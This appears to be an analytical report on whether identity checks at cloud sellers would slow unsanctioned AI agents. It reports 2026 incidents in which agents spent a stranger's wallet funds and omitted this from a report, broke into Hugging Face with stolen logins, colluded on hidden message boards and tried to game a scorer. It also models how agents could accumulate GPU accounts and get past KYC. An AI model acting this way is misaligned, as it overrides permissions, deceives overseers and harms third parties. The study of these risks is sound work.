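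On the stablecoin route, the dollar could buy nearly twelve minutes of GPU time, possibly without anyone identifying the agent or a helper. But the route works only if the customer wants to pay in stablecoins and the GPU seller, or its payment company, accepts them without an identity check. Most people who buy small online services pay by card. An agent that serves them has to pass the card processor's identity check first, and will usually also need an exchange account to convert its earnings into tokens.

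## How have AI agents behaved when they lacked an account, money or permission?

Identity checks apply when someone asks for an account, but in the incidents that AI companies and outside evaluators documented in 2026, agents that lacked an account, money or permission mostly used what other people had already set up, such as a wallet, a login or a rented machine. They did so to finish tasks people had given them. None of these cases shows an agent passing a government ID check, or paying for its own computers and multiplying on them.

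### A wallet that belonged to someone else

On 26 June 2026, one of OpenAI's internal research models spent tokens from a cryptocurrency wallet without permission. Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, explains that the task was to revise a cryptocurrency trading app and run it on Sepolia, a test network for Ethereum software. Transactions there carry small fees in test tokens. The prompt didn't give the model a funded wallet or permission to spend anything.

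The model first tried to get free test tokens from services for developers, but failed. It then searched 362 wallets whose recovery phrases (words that unlock a wallet) were already public, and found one with enough tokens. In its logs, it considered whether it had permission and concluded that the spending was acceptable because the phrase was public and the tokens had no cash value. After finishing the task, it left the spending out of its final report.

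Services that give away test tokens often require a login, so a weak account check may be one reason the model got none. The wallet required no login, only its published phrase. The harm was tiny, and Grigera Naón reports that OpenAI was more worried that the model had relied on its own estimate of the harm instead of getting the owner's permission. The same reasoning might have stopped the model from taking real money, but the incident didn't test that.

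### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The July intrusion into Hugging Face involved far more agents. OpenAI had given them tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which an agent must break into a program through one particular weakness and retrieve a hidden string as proof. The agents were not supposed to have internet access. Many also had an impossible task because, by its developers' estimate, 30 to 40 percent of the test's programs can't be broken into through the intended weakness.

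METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes how agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. Some discovered that they could leave notes for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents eventually used it as a message board, and around 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to find out how the scorer worked.

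On 10 July, agents tried to open Hugging Face accounts. The site rejected some of them as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server. OpenAI told METR that it had seen no agent create an account. The bot filter was the closest thing to an identity check in the incident, although such a filter tests only whether a visitor looks like a person, not who the visitor is.

The rejections barely delayed the agents, because one of them had already found working logins that other users had accidentally exposed online. By early the next morning, the agents had found a flaw that let them read files on Hugging Face's servers. One agent chose a stolen login because the account looked well established and so was more likely to get access to a restricted dataset. An agent that takes over an account also gets its history, which cloud companies rely on when they set quotas.

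The agents got outside computing power in a similar way. They took over a program that a customer was running on Modal, a company that rents out computers, and used it as a base for the attack. Modal confirmed that the agents had not broken into its own platform. Because the customer had already signed up, the agents did not have to pass any checks Modal makes at sign-up.

The agents were more cautious about involving people. One found a way to send email from the captured machine and proposed asking a researcher for access to a dataset, but first sought the other agents' consent. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first agent dropped the idea.

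According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, obtained internal credentials, read some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from controlling one machine to having administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

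METR's account is unusually detailed, but its investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they left most of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says that any other removal important to the conclusions is noted in the text.

### Real websites in tests and ordinary work

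Anthropic's models also broke into real systems during security tests. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. One model attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. Another, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software.

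Publishing on PyPI normally requires an account with a working email address, so the model must have opened an account or used an existing one. If it opened one, it passed only a weak identity check. Anthropic found that its models worked alone, stuck to the assigned exercises and did not hide what they had done, and that some tried to stop.

OpenAI had a similar case in a test by Irregular, an outside security company. The made-up target happened to share its name with a real website. According to OpenAI, the model broke into that site, then found and used credentials for operating it. Irregular found no effect beyond the site's own data.

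OpenAI keeps a public list of cases where its models went against instructions or safety rules. According to Grigera Naón, it listed 19 incidents by mid-October, including models accessing data without permission and making unauthorised changes to business systems.

*Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) describes other cases, which Transluce, an outside non-profit research lab, found by looking for them. OpenAI agents had attacked an Australian health agency, a university library and a site for US public data. The agents were doing ordinary research tasks and turned to hacking when they couldn't find the information on the public pages. In September, agents also tried to break into a cryptocurrency exchange and trade there. They failed, but it is unclear whether ordinary security, an identity check or something else stopped them.

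### How long discovery took

| Incident | When it happened | Discovery or disclosure | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-network wallet | 26 June | OpenAI found it in an audit on 25 September | 91 days |
| Hugging Face intrusion | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July; OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July | 2 days to stop it, 9 to find the source |
| Australian agency holding Medicare data | June | OpenAI told the government on 10 September | At least ten weeks |
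| Hacking attempts on websites, found by Transluce | From March | Transluce published its report on 23 September | About six months for the earliest |

The Hugging Face attack was noisy, and the victim was watching its own systems. The quieter incidents took months to come out.

OpenAI also had earlier warnings. In May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. A security alert on 27 June led staff to an ExploitGym run, but they decided they didn't need to stop it. After an outage and a two-day investigation in early July, OpenAI fixed the weakness it had found. It restarted the tests on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

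Account names revealed little about who was responsible, because the logins belonged to innocent users. OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection by comparing the stolen credentials, a storage account and the name of an OpenAI server that appeared in both investigations. If an agent takes over a verified account, the seller's records lead investigators to the wrong person first.

### Could agents run unnoticed inside an AI company?

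An agent inside an AI company might not need an outside seller. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running "without human knowledge or permission". Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their private reasoning, and shared information about how it used and monitored them. METR then considered whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start one.

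METR concluded that AI agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust against security measures and investigation. As part of the work, a researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic, planning as a hostile Claude might. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) gives his estimate that such an agent would get caught within days, or weeks at most. The agents made obvious mistakes, and Anthropic's best models did little better than chance at telling good plans for avoiding the company's monitoring from bad ones.

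A deployment like this would run on machines that an employee may already use, under the company's cloud contract. Because no seller would see a new customer, a KYC rule for cloud companies would not delay its start. But the agents could take only about as much computing power as that employee could, and they would need other accounts to grow beyond the company.

METR has reason to be cautious about its own report, because companies could leave the exercise without a public announcement and could remove confidential details. The models are also about nine months old, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. Its finding about small deployments is therefore more likely to still hold than its finding that they wouldn't last.

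The 80,000 Hours summary also describes two other tests. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a particular OpenAI model through an account that had no credit left. It searched online for a free model and used that instead. In the other, Claude Opus 4.7 received $5,000 and four days of internet access, and was told to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in any of four runs. At $5 per GPU-hour, $5,000 would run one copy of the Kimi K3 model on sixteen H200s for about two and a half days, so an agent with no income would soon have to shut down.

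### Avoiding a check is different from passing one

These agents got what they needed by using other people's credentials, access their developer had given them, or resources that were open to everyone. In another example of the last approach, OpenAI agents used a largely dormant German programming wiki as a private message board for about two months, according to Fortune (2026).

This evidence shows that a strong identity check at sign-up does not protect an account whose owner has exposed the login, a weakness that human thieves exploit too. It does not show that agents can pass such a check. A seller could make every customer show a passport and still serve an agent that is using one of those customers' accounts. The agent would face an identity check itself only if the seller required another one during use, such as a new selfie.

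Stolen access is a poor basis for growth, though, because the owner can cancel it and it provides only as much computing power as the owner can use. When Hugging Face revoked its credentials, the remaining agents there lost their access, and some waited for it to return. Access was harder to remove inside OpenAI. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator rights.

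### What no agent has yet shown

No agent completed the growth loop in any of these incidents, which is the most important gap in the evidence. The number of agents attacking Hugging Face rose because OpenAI kept starting new ones, which then found the message board. The agents ran on OpenAI's computers throughout and used the outside machines to carry out commands. When a large share of the agents stopped at once early on 12 July, activity fell sharply.

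There is also little direct evidence of how agents handle identity checks. In 2025, models struggled with simulated know-your-customer (KYC) checks in the UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench tests, but that result is too old to be a good guide to current models.

The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring. The agents already had computers to run on and a task to complete, so they had little reason to rent more. It is disputed whether an agent that did want more could buy it. The record also mostly covers models that developers were testing or using themselves, and whose actions they could review later. If someone privately ran an open-weight model and told it to multiply, others might have no transcript to check. OpenAI took 91 days to find the wallet case in its own records, so other incidents from the autumn may still be undiscovered.

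### Engineering failure or warning?

These incidents can be read as engineering failures. Soon after the Hugging Face intrusion, Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had deliberately removed or reduced the models' safeguards, and that the models were taking a hacking test, not pursuing a goal of their own. OpenAI had also connected supposedly isolated agents to the same software store and given many of them impossible tasks. In Anthropic's tests, Claude was told that real websites were simulated. On this view, developers need better isolation and working tests, and the incidents reveal little about agents that would seek resources for themselves.

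Others treat the intrusion as a warning about loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* calls it a clear case of "unauthorized resource acquisition". METR found that agents often recognised they were acting outside their task. One reasoned that the attack was "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, an AI classifier labelled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, but also labelled 66 as having a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. METR did not check these labels closely.

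The engineering reading explains well how the agents got out, but it is less convincing about why they behaved as they did, because Transluce found similar behaviour in ordinary research tasks. Anthropic also edited one transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, and Mythos 5 still attacked. Persistence probably contributes to this behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) warns that models that keep working on a problem for a long time have more chances to take unwanted actions. By the time METR called for independent investigations of such cases, it had documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions, breaking out of tests or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

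An agent could try to get past identity checks even if it has no goals of its own. The agents at Hugging Face took logins and machines because these seemed useful for passing a test. A person who wanted a self-replicating agent could give it the task of earning money and renting servers, and it would then look for accounts with the same persistence.

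## How much have identity checks slowed people who hide who they are?

There is very little direct evidence of AI agents facing strong identity checks, so the best evidence of how much these checks slow anyone down comes from people who hide who they are. They have usually got past weak checks within days, for between a few cents and a few thousand dollars. Stronger checks cost them more, mainly because they needed somebody else's identity or help. Even so, some of their operations ran for years and reached hundreds of employers or thousands of accounts.

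Few cases include all three of the figures that matter: how long the check delayed people, how much they paid to get past it, and how large their operations grew before someone stopped them.

### Buying a company without showing ID

A shell company has no real business, but it can hold a bank account, sign contracts and rent servers. That makes it a useful front for someone who can't appear in person. International rules against money laundering require that authorities be able to find a company's real owner. In practice, this depends on the firms that form companies for customers, which are supposed to ask for identity documents.

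In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether firms that set up companies for clients check who those clients are. Around 2010 and 2011, their team posed as 21 invented consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 of these firms in 182 countries. Each consultant wanted to set up a company confidentially, and nearly all asked which identity documents the firm required. The team varied the emails at random, so that some consultants came from low-risk countries such as Norway, while others had a background that suggested corruption or terrorist financing.

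Of the firms that replied, 48 percent failed to ask for proper identification, meaning a certified copy of a government photo ID, including 22 percent that asked for no identity document at all. Most American firms and about half of the others never answered, so a customer had to send about 12 emails on average to get one offer of an untraceable company. The company cost between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars and took hours or days to set up.

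Obvious warning signs made only a modest difference. In the international sample, 8.7 percent of the neutral emails led to an offer without ID, compared with 5.4 percent of those that hinted at terrorist financing. A customer who hinted at terrorist financing would have needed about 18 emails to get such an offer, instead of 12. Hinting at corruption had no such effect. Offering to pay extra for confidentiality didn't make firms more likely to agree to work without ID, but it made them less likely to demand certified documents.

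American firms were the least demanding. In a separate US sample, 41.5 percent of the firms that replied asked for no documents, compared with 16.5 percent in the international sample. Only 10 of the 1,722 American firms asked for certified copies.

Governments tightened the rules over the next decade, but Findley, Gullo and colleagues found no improvement when they repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 (*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, 2022). Of about 5,400 new approaches, 10 percent led to an offer without ID. The average number of emails needed to get such an offer fell from 11 to 10. (The starting figure is 11 because the 2022 paper counts the first round slightly differently.) The researchers call the comparison tentative because they had searched for firms more thoroughly the second time and the industry had changed.

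Both rounds measured only what firms offered. A firm that doesn't ask for identification by email may still require a passport before it files the papers, so the real number of attempts needed could be higher. The results are also several years old, and Britain has since begun verifying the identity of company directors.

### Asking banks for an account

A shell company is much more useful with a bank account. In their next experiment, the researchers registered 12 real companies in places ranging from New Zealand to the British Virgin Islands. They then asked about 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediary firms to open accounts for the companies, according to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021).

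Banks are supposed to check riskier customers more closely. *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) found that they barely did so, if at all, and that they were no keener on a company with $30 million in revenue than on one with $500,000. One possible explanation the paper considers is that banks follow fixed routines. If so, an agent's front company would face much the same questions whatever its story, and could prepare for them.

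Few banks and intermediaries seem to have been willing to skip any identification at all. Findley, Gullo and colleagues combine the 2020–21 requests for companies with those for accounts, a total of 18,710 approaches. In their text, they report 821 offers that broke the identification rules, or about 4 percent, but in their table they give 7.3 percent. For account requests alone, the rate is between 2 and 6 percent, so a customer would need between 16 and 47 attempts, compared with about 10 for a company.

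ICIJ reports that about a third of the replies that asked for ID did not specify that it had to belong to the company's real owner. An owner who wanted to stay hidden could apparently have used any representative's passport instead.

### What a phone check costs to pass

The largest cloud providers ask new customers to enter a code sent to a phone. Many social media and shopping sites do the same, and there is now a market for these codes. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduces an index of what sellers charge to verify a fake account by phone. The index launched in December 2025 and covers more than 500 platforms. The study behind it, *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), tracks prices for 197 countries.

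| Country where the number is registered | Average price of one verification, year to July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID. A verification in Japan costs almost fifty times as much as one in Britain, so the price of passing the same check depends heavily on the rules of the country where the phone number is registered.

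The price of a verification is still tiny compared with the cost of computing power. One Japanese verification costs about $5, the same as an hour on a single GPU. A thousand American verifications would cost $260, while the sixteen GPUs needed to run one copy of the Kimi K3 model cost $1,920 a day.

List prices understate the cost, since some purchases fail. When the researchers tried to verify American accounts on one social network, they succeeded 21 percent of the time with one large seller and over 90 percent with another. At the lower rate, a working account would cost about $1.24 instead of 26 cents. The index covers mostly consumer platforms, while a cloud company usually also asks for a payment card, which is harder to obtain in bulk than a phone code.

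### Thousands of accounts at one AI company

Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, of getting access anyway through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic said they had used the accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, aiming at distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another.

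Closing accounts did not end the campaigns. According to Anthropic, the developers bought access from resellers that ran large networks of accounts, and one network controlled more than 20,000 at once. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it.

The activity also went on for a long time. In their September advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI say such campaigns against American AI companies had begun by late 2024, more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. The cost of the accounts is not public.

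Most of the 24,000 accounts had probably passed only weak checks, because Anthropic only started asking some users for government ID in April. After discovering the campaigns, it tightened verification for the kinds of account the networks had used most.

Even so, the next campaign was bigger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. 93.5 The Lloyd, a radio station's news site, reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. At the peak, more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day.

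That is roughly 850 exchanges per account per day, compared with an average of about 670 per account in total in the earlier campaigns. The two counts of accounts aren't strictly comparable, since one is a peak and the other covers a whole period, and nobody has shown that tighter checks made accounts scarcer. Still, a few thousand accounts seem to be enough for very heavy use if each one is allowed to do a lot. Limiting what a new account can do might slow such a network more than adding another check at sign-up.

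Anthropic, which made these accusations, competes with the developers it names and supports export controls against China. China's Commerce Ministry called the US allegations groundless and described distillation as a common industry practice (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry's objection is mostly about whether distillation is wrong, which matters less here than whether the accounts existed. On that point, Anthropic has detailed records of its own service and says it traced some accounts to particular researchers.

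### Using somebody else's account

Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used Nvidia A100 and H100 chips through AWS, although US export rules prevented it from buying them directly. Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* notes that this became public only when Reuters journalists read Chinese procurement documents. Reuters reported in August 2024 that the university had used an intermediary and paid 200,000 yuan (about $28,000). At $5 per GPU-hour, that sum would rent sixteen GPUs for about two weeks.

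The university recorded this purchase in a public document, which is how the public learned of it, and US law did not then forbid renting the chips remotely. Although critics of the cloud industry treat the case as evasion, it therefore can't show how long an identity check would have delayed the university. It is better evidence about resale, because an American cloud company supplied restricted chips to a Chinese state institution.

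A thief can avoid even the intermediary by stealing an API key, a string of characters that lets a program send requests to a model and charge them to an existing account. In March 2026, someone stole an API key belonging to METR. Someone using a stolen key does not have to sign up, so the seller's check on new customers does not delay them or cost them money.

How much a thief can do with a stolen key depends on the owner's spending limit and how soon the owner notices. In 2024, the security company Sysdig estimated that an attacker with stolen cloud credentials could run up more than $46,000 a day in charges for AI models. That would be enough to rent GPUs for 24 copies of Kimi K3. A bill that large would be hard to miss, so a careful thief would have to spend much less.

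### Workers who passed checks for years

North Korean IT workers have got past stronger checks than most sellers of computing power use. Sanctions bar American companies from knowingly hiring them, so they apply for remote jobs under other people's names. American employers must examine identity documents for every new employee, and many also hold video interviews and pay for background checks.

The US Justice Department's case against Christina Chapman, an American who helped such workers, is one of the best documented. From October 2020 to October 2023, the scheme used the stolen identities of 68 Americans to get jobs at 309 US companies. It brought in more than $17 million, or about $250,000 per identity. In July 2025, a court sentenced Chapman to eight and a half years in prison.

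The court also ordered her to pay $176,850. If that is roughly what she earned, her help cost about 1 percent of what the scheme took in, or $2,600 for each identity. The checks did slow the scheme in one respect, because it used only about two new identities a month. But each identity was used for four or five jobs, since no employer could see where else the same person was working. GPU sellers can't see a customer's accounts with other sellers either.

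Other groups have lasted longer. In December 2024, US prosecutors charged 14 North Koreans over a scheme that had allegedly earned at least $88 million in about six years.

KnowBe4, a company that trains staff to recognise cyberattacks, caught its impostor much faster. In July 2024, it revealed that it had hired a North Korean software engineer after four video interviews and a background check, which he passed because he used a real American's identity. He began loading malicious software onto his company computer as soon as he received it. KnowBe4's security team noticed and cut off the machine within about half an hour.

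The workers in the Chapman case mostly did the jobs they were paid for, while KnowBe4's recruit behaved like an attacker on his first day. An agent that paid its bills and did ordinary work would be more like the workers who lasted three years.

### Time, price and scale

| Case | Time the check cost | Price of getting past it | Scale reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell companies | Hours or days to form a company, plus the wait for a willing firm | A few hundred to a few thousand dollars per company | One offer for every 10 to 12 emails; nobody tested a larger scale |
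| Phone-verified accounts | Not measured | $0.08 to $4.93 each in the five countries above | Sellers keep millions of verifications in stock |
| Fraudulent Claude accounts | Unknown, but networks replaced banned accounts | Unknown | About 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges, then 151 million exchanges in a later campaign |
| Shenzhen University | No sign of any | About $28,000, including the computing power | One university's purchase |
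| METR's stolen key | None at sign-up | None at sign-up | At most what the owner's account allowed |
| North Korean workers, Chapman case | An ordinary hiring process, often some weeks | Perhaps $2,600 per identity for the helper | 309 US companies in three years |

Data on time are the hardest of the three to find. Investigators and companies count accounts, victims and money, but seldom record how many days someone spent trying to get past the checks. The emails to company-formation firms come closest to providing this, because the researchers made the attempts themselves.

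### Successes that nobody sees

Most of these cases are public because the concealment eventually failed. Anthropic can count only the fraudulent accounts it found. Prosecutors know about the jobs in the Chapman case because they searched her home. Someone who hid well enough would not appear in any court file or company report, so the known cases probably understate both how long concealment can last and how much it can achieve.

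A list of famous evasions is also biased in the other direction, making checks look weaker than they are. People who give up when a website asks for a passport leave no trace either, so nobody counts them as a success for the check.

The field experiments avoid the first problem. Findley and his colleagues knew how many emails they had sent, so they could count refusals and silence as well as offers. Silence is still hard to interpret, because a firm might ignore an email that looks suspicious or might never answer strangers. The researchers therefore sent a harmless enquiry to the firms that had not replied, and the vast majority ignored that too. This suggests that most of the silence was not caused by firms screening out suspicious customers.

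### Where checks have reduced abuse

The same experiments provide some of the best evidence that checks can work. In several countries that regulate company-formation firms, almost every firm that replied asked for identity documents. A customer seeking an untraceable company needed more than 25 attempts in an offshore financial centre, compared with about 10 in the rich countries of the OECD. Offshore centres had come under heavy international pressure to tighten their rules, while the United States did not regulate these firms.

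Findley, Gullo and colleagues compared each country's 2010 regulations with how its firms behaved, and found that the regulations accounted for only about 17 percent of the variation. They suggest that later reforms achieved little partly because many countries set up registers in which companies declare their owners, but did not require proof. The British register, for example, came to include an owner called Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven".

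Photo ID rules for phone numbers seem to have raised the price of fake accounts in Japan and Australia, and the Cambridge researchers argue that this probably reduces abuse there. When Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, sellers suspended verifications with Russian numbers from September 2025 but kept selling numbers from other countries. A national rule can greatly reduce the local supply but do little to stop buyers who will accept a number from any country.

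### What would be different for an agent

An agent would do better than a person at the parts of a check that take patience. Suppose each email to a company-formation firm has an 8.7 percent chance of producing an offer without ID, independently of the others. The chance of at least one offer after *n* emails is then

1 − (1 − 0.087)ⁿ,

which is 66 percent for 12 emails and 99 percent for 50. A person might write to a few firms a day and get discouraged. An agent can write to all fifty in a minute, so the delay shrinks to however long the first willing firm takes to answer. The experiment is an unusually close match for an agent's situation, since the invented consultants never had to show a face or speak to anyone.

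Agents can also manage many accounts at once without getting tired or mixing up their cover stories. Copies of an agent could do the work of four remote jobs, while a person with that many would eventually run out of hours. So the human figures probably overstate how much time an agent would lose to the weaker checks.

Checks that require a body or documents would be harder for an AI agent to pass than for a person. The North Korean workers could appear on video calls themselves, but they still needed stolen identities and an American helper. An agent would also need someone to supply the face. It would start with no history, while cloud companies base their quotas on payment history and banks compare new customers with years of records. The Chinese developers that Anthropic accused had staff, money and established businesses before they obtained any fraudulent accounts, whereas an agent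 on its own would first have to earn the money.

Punishment also works differently for agents, because it can deter only the people who help them. Chapman's sentence may discourage others from helping, but no court can imprison an agent, and a copy that loses an account can try again.

If a company or government backed the agent, its disadvantages would largely disappear. It would start with the same money, documents and willing people as the operations described here, and could probably expand faster than they did.

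## Would the checks delay an unsanctioned agent population by days or by months?

The checks would probably delay an unsanctioned population by days at first and by months later. The agents could have their first server within hours or days, and a few hundred GPUs within weeks. Thousands of GPUs would probably take months, because the agents would have to keep about a thousand accounts open while sellers kept closing some of them. At that size, the rent might stop the agents before any identity check did. Nobody has observed such a population, so these estimates come from a simple model with some guessed inputs.

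The length of the delay matters because people can take months to notice unsanctioned agents. The quieter agent incidents of 2026 took between ten weeks and six months to come to light. A four-day delay in growth would end long before anyone knew to look, but a delay of several months would give investigators a fair chance of finding the agents before it ended.

### The dispute over buying computing power

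METR's 2024 analysis of "rogue replication", in which AI agents copy themselves and spread outside human control, found no decisive barrier to it. That leaves open how long checks would delay agents, since a barrier that isn't decisive can still hold an agent back for half a year. A year later, *The AI Risk Spectrum* suggested that the remaining barriers could fall within a few generations of models. It also warned that once agents replicate reliably, shutting down servers will no longer work as a safeguard.

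In 2024, people who work on AI safety argued online about whether anyone could cut such agents off from computing power. One side thought it would be hard to stop agents from making money through crime, but relatively easy to stop them from spending it on computers. They argued that a larger population is easier to notice because it does more, and that once it spends large sums it has to fool the police as well as the sellers. The other side replied that an agent needs only ordinary eight-GPU servers, and that the market for those would be very difficult to control. One participant had rented three of them the week before without any identity check.

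The two sides disagreed less than it seems. Those who thought the market would be hard to lock down did not expect agents to get even 5 percent of the world's GPUs, and they agreed that governments could limit the agents' scale. Their opponents mostly argued about what authorities could do if they tried. Sellers' terms in 2026 reflect a market that few authorities are trying to control, where an agent with money can probably find a seller.

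A similar argument took place in 2026, after METR's report on the Hugging Face intrusion. A sceptic asked how agents could run unnoticed if computing power was scarce and expensive. The reply was that scarcity only affects the price, that an agent with money can pay it, and that many providers will sell without asking questions. People also often steal scarce and expensive things.

The sceptic is right about theft, because an owner who finds a stranger using their GPUs has lost something and has a reason to investigate. But scarcity does little to expose an agent that pays its bills on time, since the seller has lost nothing.

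### A small model of accounts

Suppose that sellers accept *a* new accounts a day from the population, that each account may rent *q* GPUs, and that an account lasts *L* days on average before its seller suspends it. Each day the population gains *a* accounts and loses about one in every *L* that it already has. After *t* days, the number of rented GPUs is

a·q·L·(1 − e^(−t/L)).

At first sellers close almost no accounts, and the population adds *a·q* GPUs a day. As the population grows, sellers close more accounts each day, until closures match openings and growth stops at *a·q·L* GPUs. The population reaches half that size after about 0.7 × *L* days and 90 percent of it after about 2.3 × *L* days.

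If the target is 8,000 GPUs and each account can rent one eight-GPU server, the agents need 1,000 accounts open at the same time. If the GPUs were H200s and each pair of servers ran 54 sessions of Kimi K3, they would support 27,000 agent sessions. The table also gives the time to reach 300 GPUs, enough for about a thousand sessions. All the values of *a* and *L* are illustrative.

| Accounts accepted per day (*a*) | Mean days before suspension (*L*) | Ceiling in GPUs | Time to 300 GPUs | Time to 8,000 GPUs |
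|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 240 | Never | Never |
| 1 | 180 | 1,440 | 42 days | Never |
| 10 | 30 | 2,400 | 4 days | Never |
| 10 | 180 | 14,400 | 4 days | 146 days |
| 100 | 30 | 24,000 | Less than a day | 12 days |

Suspensions cannot delay the first server, because it needs only one accepted account. With ten new accounts a day, they also barely delay the first few hundred GPUs, since the population reaches 300 GPUs in four days whether accounts last one month or six. Suspensions matter much more with one new account a day. The population then takes 42 days to reach 300 GPUs if accounts last six months, and never reaches that size if they last one month.

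Suspensions greatly affect whether and when the agents reach 8,000 GPUs. If sellers accept ten accounts a day and close each one after a month on average, the agents never reach a third of that number. If accounts last six months, they reach 8,000 in 146 days. Faster sign-ups can make up for short-lived accounts. At 100 acceptances a day, the agents need only 12 days, even if accounts last a month.

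The limit on each account matters just as much. With ten acceptances a day and a 30-day account life, the population would never reach 8,000 if each new account could rent only eight GPUs. If a seller raised that instant limit to 32 to please honest customers, the ceiling would be 9,600 and the population would reach 8,000 in 54 days.

### How realistic the inputs are

The evidence is best for *q* because sellers publish their limits. The limits for a new account range from zero GPUs at the largest clouds to 32 at Nebius, so eight is a reasonable middle value for sellers that offer immediate access.

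Eight GPUs can run a capable agent, though not always the best one. Kimi K3 needs sixteen H200s with a fast link between them, so an account limited to eight GPUs cannot run it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) notes that Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a mid-sized open-weight model, runs on two H100s, which cost $5 to $8 an hour from cloud providers. One such account could run four copies.

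Nobody has measured *a*, the rate at which agents would obtain accounts, and the human cases imply very different values. The North Korean workers in the Chapman case got jobs at 309 companies in three years, an average of one every three and a half days. If agents obtained GPU accounts at that rate and each account lasted 180 days, the population would level off at about 400 GPUs and take eight months to reach 300.

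The networks that resold access to Claude worked much faster. Anthropic counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or 66 a day if the networks took a whole year to collect them. At that pace, with a 30-day account life, agents would have 8,000 GPUs in about three weeks. This comparison overstates how fast agents could grow, because those accounts gave access to a model, mostly after weak checks, and the people behind them did not have to pay for a GPU server on each one. A job application is also a poor stand-in for a sign-up form. Still, the two cases differ by a factor of more than 200, and much of that difference is probably due to how much each seller or employer asked for.

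The evidence for *L* is even weaker. Hugging Face cut off its intruders within two days, OpenAI took 91 days to find the wallet incident in its own records, and the Chapman scheme lasted three years, but none of these cases involved a GPU seller reviewing a paying customer. An account with paid bills and no complaints might easily last more than 180 days.

The formula also assumes that sellers close accounts one at a time. A seller that catches one account can look for others with the same source of payment or pattern of use, and might close fifty in an afternoon. In that case, *L* would shrink as the population grew. Sellers that raise quotas automatically have the opposite effect. They let older accounts rent more, so *q* grows with age, and a population that could wait would need fewer than 1,000 accounts.

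### When agents open accounts for each other

So far, *a* has stayed fixed however many agents there are. This fits a population with one human helper who opens every account. If the agents can open accounts themselves, a larger population will open more.

Let *r* be the number of new accounts that each existing account leads to per day. If *r·L* is below 1, an account typically closes before it has replaced itself, and there is still a ceiling, now at

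a·q·L / (1 − r·L).

If *r·L* is above 1, there is no ceiling and growth compounds. Epidemiologists use the same test for a disease, which spreads if each patient infects more than one other person before recovering.

When accounts last 30 days, a population keeps growing only if each account leads to at least one new account a month. In the earlier example, sellers accept the population ten times a day and it stalls at 2,400 GPUs. If each of its accounts also led to a new one every 50 days, the ceiling would rise to 6,000, still short of the target. If each led to a new one every ten days, the population would reach 8,000 GPUs in 31 days and keep growing.

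An agent on a rented server, and every copy of it, can fill in forms, answer emails and explain its supposed business to a support team. If sellers require nothing more, *r* could be far above the dividing line. The loop breaks only if sellers also require something that is not duplicated when an agent is copied.

If a seller requires a different real person for each account, copying an agent a thousand times does not give it any more identities to sign up with. The agents would have to recruit people, and the first formula would apply again, with *a* set by the pace of recruitment. Human review has a similar effect, because a team that can review forty applications a day will approve at most forty, however many agents apply.

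Neither the supply of human helpers nor the pace of human review is a fixed limit. A population with a larger income can pay more helpers, so recruitment may also compound, though more slowly, and each new recruit has information that could help the police. Reviewers judge customers largely by documents and conversation, which language models are good at producing, and a seller with a growing backlog may automate the reviews.

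### Does money run out before identities do?

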